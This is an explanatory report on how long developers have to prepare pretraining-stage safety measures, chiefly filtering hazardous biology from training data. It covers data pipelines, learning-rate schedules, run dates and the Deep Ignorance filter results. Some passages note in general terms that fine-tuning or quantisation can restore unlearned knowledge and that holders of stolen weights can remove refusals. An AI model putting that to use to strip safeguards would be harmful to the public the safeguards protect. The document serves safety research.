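# Lead times for pretraining-stage safety interventions such as data filtering

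## What pretraining is and which safety measures belong to it

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in training a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants and coding agents. During this stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. It gains most of its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, law and programming this way, and later training mainly shapes how it uses that knowledge.

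Developers add many of their safety measures after pretraining, when they train the model to refuse harmful requests or filter its inputs and outputs. A smaller group of measures must be part of pretraining itself because it affects the text the model learns from or the way the model is built. Researchers must have these measures ready before the run begins, well before anyone uses the model, because a large run costs too much to restart for an improvement found partway through.

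### How developers make a language model

Pretraining begins with collecting text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual sources: web pages copied by crawlers, digitised books and material annotated by people. Developers clean this text, score it for quality, remove questions from tests they will later give the model, and decide how much of the mixture should come from each source. Safety is usually a small part of this process. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining relies on simple filters that remove a little harmful content, such as pages from particular web addresses or pages with explicit profanity.

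Software then cuts the text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, which the model reads and predicts. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a passage. The training program compares the prediction with the real token and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. This process repeats across the whole collection. Modern models often go through trillions of tokens (*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026), and recent commercial systems use hundreds to thousands of tokens for each weight. At 1,000 tokens per weight, a fairly small model of 8 billion weights would read 8 trillion tokens, too many for people to check by hand.

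Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) illustrates this with two versions of one small model, both given the same message from a person who feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base version treats the message as text to continue, since nothing in its training has marked such a message as the start of a conversation. The other version, which has had later training, behaves like an assistant.

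Training used to have two main stages, pretraining and post-training, but developers have recently added others between them (Wolfe 2026, *Notes on Midtraining*). One of these, midtraining, is shorter than pretraining and uses a smaller, more selective set of text, often heavy in code, mathematics and worked questions. The model still predicts the next token, but the quality of the text changes and, in many runs, so does the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text moves the weights. *ReMiT* (2026) describes the learning rate falling rapidly to nearly zero during the stage. The boundaries between stages are loose. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024. Some researchers call the same stage annealing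 and count it as the end of pretraining.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens of more selected material. They filtered both sets to remove hazardous biology. If they had filtered only the first set, the models could still have learned the same material from the second.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a comparatively small set of examples of the behaviour its developers want, and reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good answers or completed tasks. During post-training, the base model becomes an assistant or an agent and learns to refuse some requests.

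Developers evaluate the resulting model's abilities and risks, use it internally, and release it to customers. Internal use and release are separate decisions. In December 2026, IANS reported in *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had postponed the general release of some advanced models and separately limited internal use of another while testing continued.

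The data freeze is the date after which the contents and proportions of the pretraining data are no longer meant to change. Lead time is the interval between when a safety method must be settled and when a model built with it is in use. For example, if a developer settles a filter on 1 January, begins using the model internally on 1 August and releases it on 1 October, the lead time is seven months to internal use and nine months to release. The lead time to release is relevant to misuse by customers, but the lead time to internal use matters if the model helps to build its successor, because it can then do harm as soon as staff start using it.

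### Three ways to intervene in the base model

A pretraining-stage intervention is a safety measure that changes the base model's data, architecture or training method. Architecture means how many layers the model has, how they connect, and what passes between them.

A developer can leave text out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dual-use biology, which can be used for both legitimate research and serious harm, so that their models would never learn it.

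A developer can also add safety-related text to the pretraining data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* describes runs that add such text at different points, to test whether starting early makes the finished model behave more safely.

A developer can also choose the architecture or training method with safety in mind. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic now assesses significant algorithmic advances for safety and "monitorability" before it builds them into training. Monitorability means roughly how well people can follow what a model is doing.

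### Why removing knowledge is harder than adding it

Developers can fill a gap in a model's knowledge by training it on more text, but it is much less certain that they can remove something unwanted the model has already learned. OpenAI made this point in 2022 when it explained how it had filtered the training data for DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from written descriptions.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company filtered graphic violence and sexual content out of a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned images. Staff wrote a specification of each category, gathered a few hundred examples that fitted it and a few hundred that did not, and trained a classifier, a small model that sorts images into classes. They improved it by having people label the images it was likely to get wrong, and then ran it over the whole collection. The classifier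 gives each image a score, and OpenAI set the threshold for removal low enough to catch nearly all the bad images. The filters removed about 5% of the data, most of which broke no rule. OpenAI accepted this because it could always teach the model new things later, whereas making it forget was "much harder".

To check the filters, OpenAI ran an ablation, a comparison between training runs that differ in one choice, so that a difference in the results shows the effect of that choice. It trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings, one on the filtered images and one on the full set. The filtered copy produced less explicit material, but it also showed a stronger gender bias, which OpenAI had not expected. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew men almost exclusively. The filters had cut the frequency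 of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%, perhaps because the original collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often.

The repair was to give more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filters had thinned out. For each remaining image, OpenAI estimated the probability that it came from the unfiltered set and divided this by the probability that it came from the filtered set:

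$$w = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}$$

An image with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 received a weight of 4, as if it appeared four times. With these weights, the change in frequency of both words shrank to about 1%. OpenAI tested the fix by fine-tuning its existing filtered model, which then behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the examples of bias OpenAI had found. This fits the asymmetry quite well, since the missing emphasis could be restored afterwards. It also shows why a filter needs time before the main run, because OpenAI found the fault only by training a model on the filtered data, not from the specification or the classifier.

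OpenAI offered its remark about forgetting as a working rule and reported no experiment on it, but later research on language models supports it. Attempts to remove knowledge from a trained model are usually called "unlearning", and *KUDA* (2026) reviews ways of bringing that knowledge back. Fine-tuning on data the model was meant to retain can restore it, even if that data contains none of the removed material. So can quantisation, a routine step that stores the weights with less numerical precision to make the model cheaper to run. *KUDA* concludes that existing methods tend to obscure knowledge rather than remove it. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could consistently undo the tamper-resistant safeguards that existed when they wrote.

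The gap may be narrowing. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), most unlearning methods alter the dominant components of a model's internal representations, the directions in which its activity varies most, and further training easily reverses those changes. The paper proposes altering the minor components instead, and reports that much less knowledge returned in tests on biology and cybersecurity. These results come from the method's own developers and use standard research benchmarks, so they do not yet establish a safeguard for a commercial model. But if a developer could reliably remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model, it would have far less reason to settle on a data filter months in advance.

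Anyone who holds the weights of a filtered model, not only its developer, can later train it on the missing material. The degree to which a safeguard survives such training is called its tamper resistance. Even without the weights, a user can paste a document into the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazardous information supplied this way. They point out that a developer could take advantage of this by giving only trusted users access to a database of dual-use material.

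That possibility makes over-filtering a less serious mistake than under-filtering, though it still has drawbacks. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a forum post, argues that developers could leave out offensive cybersecurity knowledge with little loss of general ability. A commenter objected that a model ignorant of security would write insecure code, which people would then put on the internet. The post's author replied that the model should keep what programmers need to avoid common vulnerabilities, and that most programmers have no use for techniques to exploit them. Before the data freeze, the developer has to decide which security knowledge to keep.

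The asymmetry applies less directly to added text, because adding is easier than removing and a developer could in principle wait until post-training. The argument for starting early is that by post-training the base model has already learned habits from the rest of its text, which later training may hide without replacing. In the experiments of *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, models trained on the safety data early generally held up better after ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics.

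The obstacle to changing a model's architecture is more mechanical. The weights fit the computation they were trained in, so a substantially different design needs new training. Smaller changes remain possible. Tu and colleagues describe structural adjustments in midtraining that let a model handle longer texts.

### Safeguards that a developer can replace

Many familiar safeguards are outside the base model, and developers can revise them while the product is in use. An output classifier checks the model's output and blocks it if it looks dangerous. If people find a way past it, the developer can train a better classifier without changing the model. Developers can just as easily rewrite a rule about refusals in the model's standing instructions, and they can revise refusals learned in post-training with another round of post-training. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists measures in the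 image model itself as well as refusals by ChatGPT, which declined to write image prompts on some sensitive subjects. According to the UA.News article *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic held back the launch of some models in 2026 while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, which it could do after the models existed.

These outer safeguards depend on the developer controlling access to the model. *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the filtering experiments by EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that took part in them, says that suppressing knowledge this way is plausible only where users reach the model through channels the developer monitors. Someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights can run the model without the classifier and fine-tune the refusals away. Their copy will still lack any knowledge the base model never learned, at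 least until someone trains it in.

The same permanence makes mistakes hard to correct. A developer can fix a bad output classifier while the product is still in use, but a bad pretraining filter affects every model built on that base model, and the next full opportunity to correct it is the next pretraining run. Researchers therefore need to know how long they have to develop and test these measures before a run begins.

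## How a large training run is scheduled and when its data is fixed

Developers prepare for a large training run in steps, from collecting text to testing the data mixture on small models and arranging a cluster of chips. Most steps use the output of the one before, so a safety filter that changes an early step can force the developer to repeat several later ones. A filter that acts near the end of the sequence can be added later with much less disruption.

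Of the sources used here, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this work in the most detail. It covers models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data, code and logs along with the weights. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers a model with 405 billion weights, which was close to frontier scale when Meta released it.

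### From web pages to a training set

The Olmo team started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and took nothing newer than 31 December 2024. It also ran its own crawl for academic papers, which collected 238 million PDF files. A developer that adds a source after this point has to put the new documents through every later step and check them for duplicates against the existing collection.

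Extraction turns raw pages into plain text. Meta built its own software for this and found by experiment that leaving in markdown, the symbols that mark headings and bold type, harmed a model trained mainly on web pages. Changing the extraction software alters the text of many documents, so the developer has to repeat the search for duplicates and the quality scoring.

Simple rules cut the Olmo team's web collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. The rules removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and text in languages other than English. Tightening these rules would only shrink the collection, but loosening them would add documents not yet checked for duplicates.

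The team removed duplicates in three passes. The first deleted exact copies, which made up 67% of the documents. The second removed near-copies, such as one article published on two sites with different page headers, and kept the most recent version. The third deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, many of them menus and other boilerplate. About 9.7 billion documents remained.

Classifiers then sorted these documents by topic, into 24 topics, and gave each document a quality score. The team divided every topic into 20 quality bands, which made 480 groups, and could use a different amount of each. Replacing the quality classifier at this stage would have moved many documents to another band, and the team would have had to set the amounts again.

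The Olmo pipeline also filters personal information from PDFs, and the work on that filter gives some idea of what filtering hazardous knowledge involves. The team first tried to define which details to remove, and found that the answer depended on the kind of document. For example, a person's name and employer are meant to be public in a conference paper but not in a bank statement. Human annotators helped work out the categories. One language model then checked the first page of each document for sensitive details, a smaller one classified the document from its first 5,000 characters, and a set of rules combined the two results. The filter removed 4.9% of the documents it examined. Running it was probably easier than developing the rules, which took several rounds of trial and error.

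A safety filter takes the least work to add after the developer removes duplicates. For the Olmo web pages, the filter would then have had to score 9.7 billion documents instead of 38.8 billion. Filtering out documents creates no new duplicates, so the developer doesn't need to repeat the earlier steps, only to revisit the proportions of the data mix and whatever depends on them.

### Setting the proportions and the length of the run

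After cleaning its data, the Olmo team had a pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens, from which it made a training mixture of 5.9 trillion. Web pages fell from 87% of the pool to 76% of the mixture, while code rose from about 1.5% to almost 7%.

To choose these proportions, the team trained a "swarm" of very small models, each with 30 million weights, on different mixtures of 3 billion tokens. The team measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to a set of test questions, fitted a statistical model that related the proportions to the results, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted score. Meta also used small models to compare mixtures for Llama 3, then trained a larger model on the best candidate to check it. Llama 3's final mixture was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English.

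The amount of text available limits these choices. Ettinger and colleagues avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times, because further repetition helps the model less and less. Their mixture used 152 billion tokens from a collection of mathematical web pages that held 34.1 billion, so the model trained on the collection about 4.5 times. If a filter had removed a fifth of those pages, the model would have needed about 5.6 repetitions to reach 152 billion tokens, still within the limit. If the filter had removed half, the model would have needed 8.9 repetitions, and the team would have had to cut the share of mathematics or find more mathematical text. A filter that removes a small part of a large source will rarely force such a change, but hazardous material is often concentrated in small, specialised sources.

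The developer also has to decide how many tokens to train the model on. For Llama 3, Meta trained models of between 40 million and 16 billion weights and extrapolated from them to the computation it had available. The extrapolation suggested training a model of 402 billion weights on 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens. The results also suggested that small departures from the best combination of model size and token count would matter little at that scale, so a filter that removes a few per cent of the text need not disrupt the plan.

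The total affects the learning rate, which both teams set with a cosine schedule. The rate rises during a short warm-up and then falls along half a cosine wave:

$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\text{end}} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\eta_{\text{peak}} - \eta_{\text{end}}\right)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the number of training steps since the warm-up and $T$ is the planned number of steps until the learning rate reaches its final value. Because $T$ affects the rate at every step, the developer has to choose the run's length before it begins. For Llama 3, the rate fell from $8 \times 10^{-5}$ to $8 \times 10^{-7}$ over 1.2 million steps.

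In practice, developers can adjust a planned learning-rate schedule somewhat. The Olmo team planned the schedule of its 7-billion-parameter model for 5 trillion tokens, then stretched the second half to cover 5.93 trillion in total, 19% more. It planned 5.93 trillion for the larger model and stopped at 5.5 trillion, 7% early, when the learning rate was $6.21 \times 10^{-5}$, very close to the intended final value of $6 \times 10^{-5}$. A developer therefore has little reason to abandon its schedule if a filter changes the size of the data set by a few per cent.

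The cluster can take the longest to arrange, and it may set the starting date for everything else. One example is GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. In Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, notes on a podcast with the team, one member recalls that the project began about two years earlier, when the team knew a big new cluster was coming. The notes describe extensive planning and "derisking runs" over that period. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes the team as saying that several of these trial runs were very large.

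Such rehearsals bring the practical deadline forward. A developer that wants to test a safety filter in a large rehearsal needs a working version by the time the rehearsal starts, even if the final data set can still change afterwards.

### Why developers settle the data early

In principle, a filter that changes the data set makes the developer's data proportions and predictions of the model's performance out of date, because both were based on the original data. This is one argument for freezing the data early, but redoing the work can take fairly little effort.

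Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 30 million weights trained on 3 billion tokens needs about $5.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations. The Olmo team trained about five such models for every group of text whose share it wanted to set, which makes 120 models for 24 topics. Together they need about $6.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Pretraining the 32-billion-weight model took about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$, some 16,000 times as many.

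A developer can also avoid recalculating the whole data mixture each time a data set changes. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) developed a method for handling such changes, which happened repeatedly in the Olmo project. It keeps the relative proportions of the unaffected groups of data and recalculates only the share of the changed groups and the total share of the rest. They tested it on five successive changes to the data, ending with 64 groups, and judged the results using models with 1 billion weights. The method needed 74% fewer small training runs than starting again after each change, and kept 95% of the improvement from a full recalculation.

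The shortcut works best when the ideal proportions have changed little and when the changed and unchanged groups do not affect the same abilities. A filter for dual-use biology might not meet the second condition, because web pages and academic papers on biology both help a model answer the same questions. For such cases, Chen and colleagues offer a partial version that also recalculates the proportions of some unchanged groups. It needed 67% fewer runs than a full recalculation and kept 98% of the improvement.

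Predictions of the finished model's performance can also stay fairly accurate when the data changes somewhat. Meta used much smaller models to forecast Llama 3's score on a set of school science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low. This was despite part of the calculation relying on older Llama 2 models, which were trained on a different data mixture, and Meta changing the Llama 3 mixture during the run. But this is a single test of general ability, so it gives little reassurance about side effects that nobody was measuring, such as the gender bias that OpenAI found only after training an image model on its filtered data.

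Another argument is the cost of idle chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 of them waiting for a data set, at an assumed price of $2 an hour each:

$$100{,}000 \times \$2 \times 24 = \$4.8 \text{ million a day}$$

A week's delay would cost $33.6 million. Ettinger and colleagues use the same hourly price for their 1,024 chips, which comes to about $49,000 a day. The pressure to avoid delays therefore grows with the size of the cluster.

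The calculation assumes that the chips have no other use. A large developer could use many of them to serve customers, run experiments or continue post-training an earlier model, and it would then lose only the difference in value between that work and the main run. A cluster built for one enormous run may be harder to put to other uses at short notice. The developer also gets its new model later, which may well be a greater loss than the chip time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly believes that holding back the general release of the company's Mythos models probably lost it much of a lead of several months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Developers do sometimes accept such losses. Mathur reports that Anthropic moved its next run from November to January and worked on its pretraining data in the meantime.

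The best argument for freezing the data early is that a developer cannot withdraw text the model has already trained on. Suppose hazardous documents are spread evenly through the training data and a better filter is ready when the run is 30% complete. The developer can filter the remaining data, but the model has already trained on about 30% of the documents the filter was meant to remove. Developers regularly save copies of the model during training so they can recover from faults. Going back to one of these copies is of little help here, because the model began training on hazardous documents in the first hours of the run, and every copy saved after that has trained on some of them.

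To get the full benefit of the new filter, the developer would have to restart training from the beginning. Restarting 30 days into a run on 100,000 chips would discard work that cost $144 million at the price assumed above. A waiting cluster can be used for other work, but the chip-hours already used in the discarded run cannot be recovered.

This difficulty does not apply to added text or to documents the model has not yet been trained on. A developer could therefore hold doubtful documents back until late in the run and decide then whether to include them. That would give the researchers more time to assess those documents, but the developer would still need a rough filter at the start to identify them.

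### Changes made during a run

According to the Llama 3 paper, Meta made several changes to the data mixture after training had begun. It increased the share of non-English text, to improve the model's performance in other languages, and the share of mathematics. In the later stages it added more recent web pages so that the model would know about more recent events. It also reduced the share of some material that it had come to regard as low quality.

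The last of these changes is the closest to a late safety filter, because Meta found a fault in its data during the run and acted on it without restarting. This is a reasonable repair for low-quality text, since training on less of it for the rest of the run improves the model, but it would be only a partial repair for hazardous knowledge. The paper describes the changes in a short paragraph that gives no amounts, so they may have been small.

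Stopping the run to make a change seems to have been fairly easy. Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days of the run. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or for operations such as updating the configuration or the data set. The other 419 were unexpected and came mostly from faulty hardware. The run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and only three interruptions required much manual work. For a developer that already restarts its run several times a day, one more stop to load a new list of documents would add little disruption.

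Chen and colleagues describe "online" mixing, in which software adjusts each group's share of the data throughout the main run instead of settling it with small models beforehand. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) lists several methods that work during training, including one that changes the proportions smoothly to avoid sudden jumps. Developers can therefore choose whether to fix the proportions before training. However, these methods still draw on a collection that the developer has already prepared, so the developer would have to filter that collection first.

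Larger changes are common towards the end of pretraining, when the learning rate falls. The developers of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, introduced a specialised mixture at this stage, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports large improvements on many tests. The developers of Lucie, a multilingual model with 7 billion weights, added four new data sets and replaced its general web pages with mathematical ones. They chose the proportions after brief trials of four mixtures on 40 million tokens and six on 5 billion. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 8.4% after the main stage to 23.5%.

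The developer can therefore settle this late material weeks or months after the main data. However, it has less influence on some large models. When Meta added the training questions from two mathematics tests at the end of pretraining, the scores of its 8-billion-weight model rose by 24.0% on one test and 6.4% on the other, but those of its 405-billion-weight model hardly changed. Meta attributed this to the larger model already reasoning well enough without special examples. Late text about safe behaviour may not follow the same pattern, since a model may be able to behave safely and still not do so.

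The GPT-4.5 team made its main known changes to software. Its training system was performing poorly when the run began, and the team repaired it during the run. One member told the podcast, as quoted by Lockwood, that the predicted time to completion on their status display fell from about two years to something manageable after they solved a few of the problems. A developer that knows when its run will start may therefore still be badly wrong about when it will end, and its estimate of the lead time will be wrong by the same amount.

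### Dates of past runs

Few developers publish a complete schedule, so the table gives the dates they have stated and some limits on dates calculated from the length of a run. "Unknown" means that none of the accounts discussed here establishes a date.

| Model | Data freeze | Start of pretraining | End of pretraining | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Unknown | Probably early 2024 | Probably by spring 2024 | June 2024 |
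| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | No single date; sources up to the end of 2023, with changes during the run | Unknown, but by mid-May 2024 | Unknown | July 2024 |
| GPT-4.5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | February 2025, as a research preview |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | Main web data after 31 December 2024 | By early October 2025 | About 47 days after the start | November 2025 |
| Claude Mythos | Unknown | Unknown | By February 2026 | June 2026, after limited access for partners |

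Amodei wrote in early 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before. He did not separate pretraining from post-training. If he meant both, the whole process took only a few months, and Anthropic released the model soon afterwards. His statement is too imprecise to give a lead time, but it shows that a commercial developer could move from training to release within about half a year in 2024.

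For Llama 3, the length of the run follows roughly from its size. The paper gives a total of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations for the main model and a speed of about 400 trillion operations a second for each of 16,384 chips:

$$\frac{3.8 \times 10^{25}}{16{,}384 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 67 \text{ days}$$

Interruptions could have extended the 67 days to about 75, since the team was training usefully at least 90% of the time. The paper also lists a configuration with half as many chips, and using it for any part of the run would have made the total longer. The run must have started before mid-May 2024, which is 67 days before the release on 23 July, because six rounds of post-training took place between the end of the run and the release.

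Olmo 3 has the best-documented training schedule. Ettinger and colleagues report that 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The main stage took about 44.5 days, with the first 9.5 on half the cluster. Midtraining took 1.5 days, teaching the model to handle long documents took another day, and post-training took the remaining nine. The base model's version number, 1125, suggests a November 2025 release, which would mean that training began by early October.

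Each set of data therefore has its own deadline. The team needed the main mixture at least 56 days before it had a finished model to evaluate, but it could have kept changing the midtraining mixture until about 11.5 days before. A filter for hazardous knowledge has to cover both mixtures, as O'Brien and colleagues' did, so it has to be ready by the earlier date. Someone who only wants to add a small amount of safety-related text in midtraining has about six more weeks.

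These 56 days are a lower limit for a larger project. The team had worked out its methods on models with 7 billion weights or fewer, then quickly applied them to the larger model. The team notes that the figure excludes any substantial changes or new research ideas, which could have made the schedule much longer. It estimates the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 an hour for each chip. A frontier-scale run costs far more and is harder to repeat, so a developer has more reason to rehearse it first.

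General release can come months after training ends, as it did with Claude Mythos. In a reply to a critic on X on 21 October 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available only in June, about four months later. Constantin reports that in the meantime a small group of partners could use them for cyber defence while Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei was defending his company's record, and he gave months rather than exact dates.

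Those months came too late to change the model's pretraining data. The delay therefore lengthened a data filter's lead time to general release without giving the researchers more time to develop the filter. For a measure meant to protect against harm during internal use, the relevant date is February or soon after, when Anthropic's staff could have started using the models.

### What a knowledge cutoff can show

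A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or no information about events. Developers often publish it so that users know when to look up more recent information. For closed models, it may be the only public clue to when the developer fixed the training data.

The reasoning is simple if the developer adds no text after the main freeze. A data set cannot contain a document written after the freeze, so the freeze must fall on or after the date of the newest text. It must also fall before the model starts to read the data. Let $C$ be the date of the newest text, $F$ the freeze, $S$ the start of the run and $R$ the release. Then:

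$$C \le F \le S < R \quad\text{and therefore}\quad R - S \le R - F \le R - C$$

The lead time to release, $R - F$, is at least the time from the start of the run to release and at most the time from the newest text to release. The newest web pages in Olmo 3's training data date from the end of December 2024, and the model was released in November 2025, so the lead time for the main web data was at most about 11 months. It was at least 56 days.

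The range is wide because a lot of work happens between collecting the newest text and freezing the data. The Olmo team had to extract the text, remove duplicates, score the documents and choose the proportions, and it kept refining its sources as it went. It could have changed a filter during much of that time. The full 11 months therefore overstates the lead time, because it starts before the team had begun to process its newest pages.

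*OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives GPT-4.5's data cutoff as October 2023. OpenAI released the model 16 months later, as what its *GPT-4.5 System Card* calls a research preview. If the cutoff is accurate for all the data, OpenAI settled the data no more than 16 months before release. It may have done so much later than October 2023, for instance if it reused web pages collected for another model. The gap between cutoff and release could therefore reflect a long training run or the use of older data.

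The sources in a training mixture can also end at very different dates, which a single cutoff date doesn't show. The Olmo 3 mixture contains web pages up to December 2024, but its mathematical web pages stop in September 2024, its papers from one archive in April 2023, and its copy of Wikipedia in March 2023. A researcher who estimated the cutoff by testing the model on facts from Wikipedia might place it more than a year and a half too early. The resulting upper limit on the lead time would still be correct, but so high that it would be almost useless.

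Newer text in midtraining causes a worse problem, because it can make the lead time longer than the gap between knowledge cutoff and release, which is then no longer an upper limit. The developer in the earlier example settles its main data on 1 January and releases the model on 1 October. Suppose that in June it adds news articles written up to the end of May, and then gives May as the model's knowledge cutoff. The gap between cutoff and release is four months, but the lead time for a filter on the main data was nine months, and readers couldn't tell this from the published dates.

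Llama 3 may be a real example of this. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" says that the training data came from sources with knowledge up to the end of 2023, less than seven months before the largest model was released. But Meta also added newer web pages late in the run to move the cutoff forward. If the end-of-2023 cutoff reflects those additions, the text used first in training could be older, and Meta could have settled it more than seven months before release. Without a separate date for the original mixture, the cutoff sets no upper limit on the lead time for a filter that had to be ready on the first day of training.

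## Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data

A hazard filter scores every document in the training data and removes those that score too high. Running the filter takes a few days at most. It takes longer to decide what counts as hazardous, to train a classifier to recognise it, and to check that a model trained on the remaining text is still good at everything else. The developer must finish all of this before the data freeze.

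### What must be ready by the data freeze

The developer first lists the hazardous knowledge it wants the model to lack. The list has to draw boundaries inside subjects the developer otherwise wants to keep, such as biology or computer security. Keywords alone are too crude for this because hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary and concepts, as *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) explains. Even a list for a harmless subject involves some odd choices. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models ignorant of medicine but not of biology. They counted virology and neurology as medicine but not epidemiology, psychiatry or pregnancy, mostly because of the topics in their test questions.

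The developer also needs labelled examples, which are documents that experts or a capable model have marked as hazardous or harmless. It trains a classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

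Next, the developer chooses a threshold for the classifier. As with OpenAI's image filter, a low threshold catches more hazardous material but also removes more harmless material. The developer then needs replacement text, because filtering shrinks the data set and may remove much more from one subject than from others.

Last, the developer needs evidence that the model keeps its ordinary skills, which requires comparing models trained with and without the filter. The most informative tests cover the closest harmless subject, such as general biology for a filter aimed at biological weapons, because the filter is most likely to do damage there.

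### The two stages of the Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien and colleagues took their hazard list and most of their expert labels from WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on specialist biology. The questions cover knowledge related to biological weapons without being dangerous themselves. The set comes with two collections of scientific papers, one of 24,453 papers on the sensitive topics and one of 66,360 on general biology.

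The filter's first stage is a blocklist. The team had a language model pick out scientific terms from 15,231 of the sensitive papers, then confirm that each was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. Documents with two or more of these terms went on to the second stage, and the rest, about 92%, needed no further checks. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the sensitive ones, but its precision was only 44% to 58%, depending on the test set.

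The second stage runs a classifier on the flagged documents. The team built it by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents. Scientific papers alone would not have covered the variety of text on the web, so the team had one language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and had a larger one label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged.

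The classifier scored long documents in pieces and flagged a document if any piece scored above 0.0105, on a scale from 0 to 1. This very low threshold removed about 5% of the midtraining documents. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 2%.

The team compared two main versions of the filter on models with 6.9 billion weights. The strong filter removed every document the blocklist flagged, which came to 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in midtraining. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it used both the blocklist and the classifier and removed 4.96%. The team replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had approved, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on a little of their text twice.

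The removed documents included an article about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a French translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring. On StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, most of the removals were probably mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing harmless text to missing hazardous text, and they expect better classifiers to make fewer mistakes. They did not measure the filter's accuracy on the training data itself because labelling enough of it would have taken a lot of work. A commercial developer would probably want that measurement before removing a twelfth of its documents.

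### What the filtered models knew

Multiple-choice questions can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, while random guessing scores 25%. Three other language models could all answer 405 of the questions correctly from the choices alone, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those and kept 868. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The general score in the table averages four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

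| Model | Sensitive biology, multiple choice | Sensitive biology, answers rated separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | |

When the models rated each answer separately, both filters lowered their scores to about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the unfiltered model beat guessing by 18.0 points, and the model trained with the weak filter beat it by 9.0. The team suspects that some of the remaining lead comes from general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, though some real knowledge may also have survived.

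The general scores changed little. The weak filter's apparent improvement comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that filtering makes models better. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 1.7 points.

These results may slightly overstate how well the method works. The sensitive papers used to build the filter include papers on which WMDP-Bio's questions were based, so the filter's examples matched the test unusually well. A developer working on a real hazard would have to guess which documents matter most.

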